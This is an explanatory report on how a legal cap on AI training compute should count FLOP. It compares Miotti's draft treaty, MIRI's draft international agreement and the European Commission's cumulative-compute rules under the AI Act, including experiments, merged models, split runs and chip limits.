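# What a training compute cap should count: experiments, combined models and falling compute needs

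## What a training compute cap is and what it must define

A training compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation, measured in arithmetic operations, anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its supporters think the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and they want a limit that an inspector can check before such a system exists.

Andrea Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a cap as international law. The draft bans AI systems above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and has states regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the limits. The draft does not list which operations count toward these limits, and a regulator could not apply it for long without such a list.

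### Training and how to measure it

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A developer starts with more or less random values and uses computers to adjust them over a huge number of examples. One continuous process of adjustment is called a training run, though legal texts differ on where a run begins and ends.

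Pre-training is the first large run, in which a language model typically learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Post-training is any training that follows, such as fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers also run many experiments before the final run, which produces the model they release.

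All of this adjustment consists of additions and multiplications. Each addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, just as miles per hour measures how fast a car travels rather than how far.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act for developers, give two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

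C = 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

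One language model in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion parameters and processed 3.3 trillion tokens in training, so C = 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Repeated tokens count towards D each time the model processes them. Another model in the annex was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

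The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Utilisation is below 100% partly because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. One model in the annex took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, C = 370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP; the annex lists 6.5 × 10^23. At the same utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach Miotti's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over three weeks.

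That limit is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to an estimate in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By his figure, the leading models used about a thousand times as much compute as Miotti's cap would allow.

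### Why compute stands in for capability

A training compute cap uses compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is the concern. The main advantage of compute is that an inspector can estimate the FLOP from the training plan before the first chip starts, because the developer chooses the parameters, tokens, chips and schedule in advance. Capability is much harder to know ahead of time. In an essay covered by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators have no reliable way to determine a model's potential future dangers, and that judging models case by case will therefore fail.

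The number is hard to choose because nobody can predict what a training run will produce, and therefore nobody can identify the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as a reason to set their own limit low. A cap of 10^24 is a judgement about how much margin to leave, not a measured danger point.

Compute is also, as the European Commission puts it, "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A developer might use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or simulates the weather. The Commission excludes such models from its rules for general-purpose AI by also asking whether a model can competently do a wide range of things. Miotti's treaty has no such exclusion. Its definition of AI includes any artificial system that learns from data, so a weather model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP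 would be as illegal as a chatbot trained with the same amount.

Miotti does not trust the compute proxy to catch everything, so the draft separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains), however much compute they took. In principle, this covers systems the proxy misses, but enforcing it requires someone to judge capability, which the compute figure was meant to avoid.

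### Caps and thresholds

Most laws that mention training compute use it to trigger a duty. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but may still sell it. In the United States, a 2025 Senate bill summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938* would put systems trained with more than 10^26 operations through a Department of Energy testing programme. These are compute thresholds. A cap is the strictest kind, because it prohibits training above the threshold. Miotti's draft includes both a regulatory threshold at 10^21 and a ban at 10^24.

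Whether a compute threshold triggers a reporting duty or a ban matters a great deal for what the law should count. Suppose a developer plans a final run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and has already spent 5 × 10^23 on experiments. If experiments count, the total is 1.1 × 10^24. If 10^24 is a reporting threshold, the developer files a report that may not have been needed. If it is a cap, the developer has to shrink the final run by a sixth or give it up, because running it as planned would be a crime. Counting too little is also worse under a cap. A regulator who discovers that a reporting threshold missed a model can still demand the report, but once someone has trained a forbidden model, people can copy its parameters.

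Estimation error also matters more under a cap. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, a generous margin that is sensible when the result is a notification. Under a cap of 10^24, a developer who honestly reported 8 × 10^23 within that margin could have exceeded the cap by using 1.04 × 10^24.

Paperwork also costs money. EconoTimes reports that Sacks objects to a proposed safety cutoff at 10^25 because he says it could raise costs for smaller developers and give the best-funded laboratories an advantage. Counting more kinds of compute toward a cutoff would subject more of those smaller developers to the paperwork, though they could still train their models.

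### The law in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a training compute cap as of early December 2026. The closest any has come is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September. It remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined by capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines it as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also temporarily pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The summary gives no compute figure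 for the pause, but Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. If that is right, the pause would work as a temporary cap, and with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, anyone training near the limit would want to know precisely which operations count.

The year's other prominent proposals do not seem to include a cap. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September for "pacing the frontier" and on 30 November published an outline for legislation. The measures that Common Dreams lists from it are:

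- risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model
- independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside the companies
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

None of these limits the compute in a training run, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". An earlier Anthropic draft bill would let a federal judge suspend a model that posed an imminent threat of mass casualties or of more than a billion dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. As described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*,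 both powers depend on a finding of danger.

A federal cap is unlikely to pass soon. Donald Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that would be "pretty hard" even after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. For now, the only guides to how a cap would count compute are drafts and existing laws that set compute thresholds for less restrictive purposes.

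### Which arithmetic counts as a FLOP

A cap must also define its unit of compute. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter formats are less exact, but chips handle them faster, and developers have moved much of their training to them. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic when they price training runs. An 8-bit multiplication takes less work than a 32-bit one, and the texts differ on whether a cap should account for that.

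Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Taken literally, this means a run carried out entirely in 16-bit arithmetic contains no FLOP. On a more charitable reading, shorter operations are converted into 32-bit ones, but the draft gives no conversion rate. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the plain number of operations, whichever is higher. The European Commission counts every operation as one, whatever its precision.

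The table applies these rules to a run of 1.6 × 10^24 operations. It assumes that operations count in proportion to their number of bits, so one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones. MIRI's draft weighs chip performance the same way.

| Format used in the run | Miotti, converted to 32-bit | Scher and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
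| 16-bit | 0.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 0.4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Under Miotti's rule, a developer could get below a cap of 10^24 by switching formats while keeping the same model and data. Either of the other rules removes that incentive. MIRI's version also doubles the count for 32-bit training. This seems harmless given how the field now trains, though a scientific model that needed the extra precision would reach the limit after half as many operations. The Commission's rule is the easiest to apply because C = 6 × P × D counts operations regardless of format. The hardware formula needs more care because H must be the chip's peak speed in the format the run used.

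A smaller gap remains in Miotti's definition, which would miss integer operations. Some AI arithmetic uses whole numbers, and an integer operation is not a floating-point operation in any format. The Senate bill counts both, as "integer or floating-point operations".

### What the treaty text leaves open

A sentence of drafting can settle the question of precision. The harder gaps in Miotti's draft are in Article II, which bases both limits on "the compute required to develop artificial intelligence systems".

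The draft treaty does not settle whether experiments count, because "required" might mean everything the developer spent or only what it took to produce the finished system's parameters. Suppose a developer trains ten small models to compare designs, discards them, and then trains a large model using the best design. The ten trials were part of developing the large model in the ordinary sense, but none of their operations adjusted its parameters. The treaty's definition of compute doesn't resolve the question, since it covers the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" models, which includes more than development.

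It is also unclear whether the limit applies to a system or to a single training run. Article II bans *systems* above the threshold, while Article IV, on emergency plans, refers to stopping a *training run* before or immediately after it crosses the threshold. The two readings often give the same result, but they differ if a developer trains two models with 7 × 10^23 FLOP each and merges them, for instance by averaging their parameters. Neither run crosses 10^24 FLOP, but the merged system took 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A regulator would have to decide whether to add up the compute of all runs that contribute to one model.

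A fixed cap also becomes looser as training methods improve. Article III acknowledges that dangerous AI "will require fewer computing resources over time". If better methods halve the compute that a given capability needs, a cap of 10^24 permits what used to take 2 × 10^24. Miotti relies on the yearly conference in Geneva, and later on an international agency with the power to adjust both thresholds, though the parties promise only to negotiate about the agency. In a summary of the treaty, Miotti expects the limits to come down, but the draft has no measure of how fast compute needs are falling, no formula for setting a new limit from that measure, and no default for a year in which the conference cannot agree. Because Article II bans possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, every reduction would also outlaw models that people had trained legally the year before.

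## Limit each run, and control chips and research as well

Miotti's draft does not make clear whether the cap applies to a system or to a training run. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 applies its cap to each run, so an inspector can compare a run with the limit without having to reconstruct the model's history.

A limit on each run would be weak on its own, because a developer could split a large run into several small ones, and better training methods would produce more capable models from runs below the limit. The agreement therefore also limits how many AI chips anyone may hold outside monitored facilities and restricts research into better methods. The best argument for a per-run count is that it can stay simple, because the agreement doesn't rely on it alone.

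The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states and jointly control its executive council. A technical body under the council would supervise training day to day.

### The limits on training

The limits depend on the size of the run and on whether it is a new model's first training or comes later.

| Compute in the run | Pre-training of a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
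| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. At that rate, a developer could spend about $10,000 on a run before having to report it. The reporting threshold is meant to be high enough that hobbyists never cross it by accident, and Scher and colleagues add that models of this size have so far appeared innocuous.

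The developer's government must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and provide the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the half-trained model and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under that version, a run counted as approved if the supervising agency did not respond within 30 days, but the November draft dropped this provision.

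The agreement sets a lower limit on post-training because of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, and nobody can recall the published copies. The agreement lets people keep using them and is meant only to prevent large modifications, so it counts any training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, even if it is identical to further pre-training.

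The wording covers more than this purpose requires. It defines post-training as any run that follows a model's pre-training, so it also applies to new models. A developer who pre-trains a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning breaks the agreement, although the total is half of what a single pre-training run may use. This may be unintended, since the commentary on the article mentions only older models.

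The technical body can also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, though the United States or China can veto an exemption. An exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The large weather model that Miotti's treaty would outlaw could apply for an exemption.

### What counts as a run

The agreement defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" through learning or search. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers in the model or the size of each adjustment to its parameters. To find good hyperparameters, the developer trains many models with different settings and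 compares the results.

Experiments therefore get no exemption. A trial model that takes more than 10^22 FLOP to train needs approval, even if the developer deletes it straight afterwards. But its compute doesn't count towards the final run that benefits from it, because each run has its own total.

The definition is less clear about a whole search, which could count as one run or as many. Suppose a developer runs 150 trials of 8 × 10^21 FLOP each, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. If the search is a single run, as its place on the list suggests, it is illegal. If each trial is a separate run, because it optimises the parameters of a different AI, the trials are legal and the developer doesn't have to report them.

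Using a model without changing its parameters is not a training run, so a developer can test a model, or have it write text for another model to learn from, without using up any of the limit. Reinforcement learning involves both use and training. The agreement lists it as training but does not specify whether the operations used for the model's attempts at its tasks count toward the limit.

### Splitting a run

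None of the agreement's fifteen articles has a rule for adding separate runs together, and neither does MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, which goes through the articles one by one.

A developer could pre-train a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-train it three times with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. The finished model would have taken 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP without any run exceeding its limit. Per-run limits are even looser for older models. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would add 9 × 10^23 FLOP to a model from before the agreement, nine times the limit for a single post-training run.

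A few provisions come close to forbidding this. Article V bars governments from breaking up a cluster of chips to avoid registering it, but it concerns hardware. Article VIII restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", which would cover a paper on how to split runs well but might not cover the act of splitting one. In Article I, governments promise not to permit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. The coalition could invoke that promise against almost anything, but it lacks the numerical limit that a compute cap was meant to provide.

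In practice the inspectors would have to stop it. Every run in these two examples exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so each needs approval from both countries. The inspectors read the code, so they should notice that training starts from an existing model. They are free to refuse but don't have to, and a developer planning a long project can't tell in advance whether the fourth run will be approved.

Below 10^22 FLOP no inspector has to approve anything, and the agreement relies on its control of chips.

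### The limit of sixteen chips

Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s must keep it in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition. Chips belong to the same cluster if they sit in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would help confirm that nobody was doing forbidden training.

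Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly to fit the training limits. The hardware formula C = N × L × H × U, rearranged, gives the time that a run takes:

L = C / (N × H × U)

They assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second. The chips need about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP, and a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach 10^24.

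The table extends the calculation to other clusters and adds the date by which the plan expects governments to have registered them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
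| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

From 10,000 chips down to 16, governments would find each size of cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. (Article V is stricter on paper, and gives them 120 days to find and consolidate all of them.)

For people outside the declared facilities, the chip limit makes up for the lack of a rule on splitting runs. Sixteen H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, whether their owner uses them for one run or a hundred.

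The operator of a declared facility could get around the cap by splitting a large training run into smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s finishes a run of just under 10^22 FLOP in about 17 minutes. In a day and a half, it could complete more than a hundred of these, each continuing from where the last one stopped, and produce a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The inspectors who monitor the chips would see this and could reasonably object that the runs are really one. But Article IV allows runs of this size without oversight or approval, and the definition doesn't specify where a run ends. Adding a sentence to Article II that treats successive runs on the same parameters as a single run would close this gap.

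The chip limit is also hard to enforce for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips and could probably find one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) has since broadened the definition of a covered cluster to include any with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The original definition made it too easy to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters that nobody had to register.

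### Why the agreement restricts research

Because better training methods loosen any fixed cap, Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty has to restrict research as well as compute.

Some of the progress in methods is gradual. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. The largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored would then shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

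Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the training limits would never apply to it.

Article VIII therefore restricts research into:

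- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper in compute
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or around the limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would sort this research into a banned category and a controlled one, which scientists could pursue under monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The earlier version was much broader, restricting any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft covers only "significant" or "dramatic" improvements, which restricts less research but leaves officials to decide what those words mean.

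The November draft also introduced a list of approved techniques. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the list, and inspectors check the code against it. As MIRI describes it, methods from before the agreement would pass, and anything newer would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research. Inspectors approving a legal run of 10^23 FLOP might therefore also discover an illegal research programme behind it.

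But a researcher would probably first try out a new method below 10^22 FLOP, where the list doesn't apply. To find such work, governments would depend on whistleblowers, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they admit that governments might miss a handful of people pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware.

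The design depends on two assumptions, which MIRI calls gambles. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. The second is that secret research after that will not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train one. The technical body could lower the limits if either assumption began to look wrong, but it would have to notice in time.

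### Objections to the agreement

Most scientists would resist the restrictions on research, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI systems, giving up the American lead, exposing sensitive information to foreign inspectors and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

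They respond to the concern about authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps ten people or fewer would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon. But someone who thinks it is many decades away, or impossible, is being asked to accept the monitoring of researchers now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come. Redrafting the safeguards won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how likely superintelligence is.

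The compute limit can look far too low. It is a tenth of the amount at which the EU only presumes systemic risk. Sixteen H100s would take about 2,000 years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, Sacks's figure for the leading models. The agreement would also forbid people to train models like today's frontier models, which MIRI, its drafter, doesn't believe are dangerous in the relevant sense.

MIRI replies that because the danger point is unknown, governments should brake, like a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead in the fog. It also expects any such agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time 10^24 FLOP will be enough to train a more capable model than it can today. These are reasons to set the limit below the frontier, but they don't establish how far below. MIRI says it is not tied to its numbers, and a government that put more weight on the lost benefits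 could raise the limit to 10^25 FLOP and keep the rest of the proposal. A higher limit would also be easier to police, because larger runs need more chips.

Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, a practice called inference scaling. A limit on training doesn't count this extra computation, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Scher and colleagues list inference scaling as an early sign that their approach may be becoming less effective. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at MIRI, examines the problem for the agreement's three thresholds.

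In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. The agreement lets people keep every model that exists when it takes effect, so this would still have to be true on that day. If one of those models could already do much of the work of AI research, limits on new training would come too late. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible to verify.

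## Count all compute that contributed to the model

When a developer trains a model further, the new run starts from the parameters that the last one produced, so the finished model's abilities come from all of its training. People who favour a cumulative count therefore conclude that a cap should apply to total training compute, however the developer divided it between runs.

Counting all contributing compute closes the main gap in MIRI's agreement. Under its per-run limits, a developer could legally follow a pre-training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP with three runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Under a cumulative cap of 10^24 FLOP, only the first of the three would be legal, because the second would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^24. The law also wouldn't need to define where a run begins and ends, because splitting one large run into a hundred small ones doesn't change the total.

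A cumulative count needs a rule about where to stop, because there is no obvious limit to what contributed to a model. Some of the training data may come from another model, which was trained on the output of a third, and the engineers may have chosen their settings after thousands of experiments.

The European Union and California both count training compute cumulatively, but neither caps it. A developer whose total passes their thresholds may continue but takes on duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. Their counting rules are still the most useful precedents for a cap, although no developer has yet risked losing a model by counting honestly.

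### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, this total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model). The European Commission thinks methods change too quickly for a complete list, so the annex to its July 2025 guidelines starts from the general rule that developers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

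Any compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts, whether in pre-training or later. The general rule should also count the compute a model uses to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning, since it could not improve without those attempts. MIRI's agreement leaves open whether this compute counts.

The compute used to generate private synthetic data also counts, including compute spent on samples the developer throws away. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find those 10.

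When a developer builds a model from existing parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters counts toward the new model's total. This applies both to merging models and to starting a new training run from an old model's parameters.

The Commission uses this full count only for the systemic-risk threshold. For less powerful models, it counts only the compute that directly updates parameters, so a small developer doesn't have to work out how much compute went into its synthetic data.

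### What developers may leave out

The Commission lists six kinds of compute that developers need not count, and adds that the list may change.

Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A developer who collects billions of web pages can't know which ones a chatbot wrote, let alone how much compute that took.

Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) are exempt because they measure a model without improving it. Counting them would also give developers near a threshold a reason to test less.

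Research is exempt if it improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". For example, when engineers train small trial models and then delete them, the final model benefits from what the engineers learned but inherits no parameters or data from the trials. The exemption also covers failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer discards the results, but compute spent on rejected samples from a successful batch does count.

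The exemption for recomputing activations is technical. During training, a computer can delete these intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. The Commission gives no further reason for excluding this compute, but repeating the arithmetic adds nothing to what the model learns.

It also gives no reason for exempting the training of teacher models, whose outputs another model learns to imitate in distillation. One likely reason is that counting this compute would be impractical. A developer may know very little about how another company trained the teacher, and a single teacher can have hundreds of students, each of which would have to count all of the teacher's training compute.

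The exemption for auxiliary models is the hardest to reconcile with the general rule. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the main model's answers, and a value function predicts how well an attempt will turn out. The main model learns from those scores, so the compute that trained the reward model surely contributed to the main model's capabilities. Perhaps the Commission wanted to count compute for only one model at a time.

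The table applies these rules to an imaginary model.

| Step | FLOP (× 10^24) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that taught engineers a better design | 2 | No |
| Training a larger teacher model | 30 | No |
| Generating private data with the teacher, including discarded samples | 0.5 | Yes |
| Pre-training | 8 | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | Yes |
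| Safety tests | 0.1 | No |
| **Total counted** | **9.5** | |

The developer used a total of 4.18 × 10^25 FLOP, but only 9.5 × 10^24 counts, which is just under the threshold. Without the teacher model's compute, the total is 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, still over the threshold. The exemptions therefore determine whether the developer has to notify anyone, and under a cap they would determine whether the model is legal.

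Some of these exemptions would be easy to exploit under a cap. Read literally, the exemption for public synthetic data would let a developer exclude the compute it used to generate private data by publishing that data. Few companies would give their data to competitors just to avoid a notification, but some might do it to make a forbidden model legal. A cap could close this gap by exempting only public data that somebody else generated.

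### Estimating the total

Developers must estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts. If they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, they must keep track of the total for as long as the model is in use, because the Commission treats everything a company later does to its own model as part of the same model. A company that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then gives it two updates of 6 × 10^23 FLOP each passes the threshold with the second update, at 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, possibly long after release.

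If a model's compute total could never go down, a developer whose model had reached the cap could never train it again, even to fix a safety flaw. Developers could leave some room under the cap for repairs, or the regulator could exempt small repairs. An exemption would need its own limit, to stop developers from splitting a large training run into a series of small repairs.

Developers may use any method to estimate compute if they document their assumptions. The Commission allows an error of up to 30%, partly because developers have to make the estimate before training is complete. A cap could keep this margin but require the estimate plus 30% to stay under the limit, so that the developer bears the risk of error. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the highest permissible estimate would be about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

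### How the rules changed after the draft

In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published a draft for comment titled *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft excluded research, prototypes, small test runs and hyperparameter tuning from the compute count because they came before the large pre-training run.

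The final version instead counts early compute if the model inherits parameters or private data from it, and exempts it if only people learned from it. This is a better rule for a cap, since a developer can't avoid it by doing some of the training early and calling it preparation. But it makes it less clear whether hyperparameter tuning counts. The draft exempted tuning by name, whereas the final text doesn't mention it. If a program tests thousands of settings and picks the best without anyone looking at the results, it is hard to say that only people learned from that compute.

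The draft had no exemptions for public synthetic data, teacher models or auxiliary models. It did let developers make reasonable estimates for synthetic data they got from someone else, because a buyer may not know how many samples the seller rejected. It was also stricter about precision, allowing approximations without question only if they changed the result by less than 5%.

The European Commission does not appear to have revised the counting rules in 2026. As of May 2026, the download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed only the version of 18 July 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The May listing doesn't rule out a revision in July 2026, but the content that Mayer Brown describes matches the 2025 text, so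 the dates are probably mistakes.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When another company modifies the model

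Many companies fine-tune models that somebody else trained. If they all took on the original developer's duties, a small business that adapted a large model to answer customer emails might have to assess systemic risk.

The Commission therefore uses a one-third rule. A company that modifies another's model becomes responsible for the result, as its "provider", if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the cutoff is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

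The threshold rises with the size of the original model because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on a given set of documents, for example, takes about ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models but miss major changes to small ones.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. Its *General FAQ* presents the rule as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden.

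The one-third rule would be far too lenient for a cap. A company could add 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without becoming the modified model's provider, even though 10^25 FLOP is enough on its own for the Commission to presume systemic risk. The AI Office's draft would have made the company a provider, because it set the cutoff at a third of the legal threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, regardless of how much compute the original model used.

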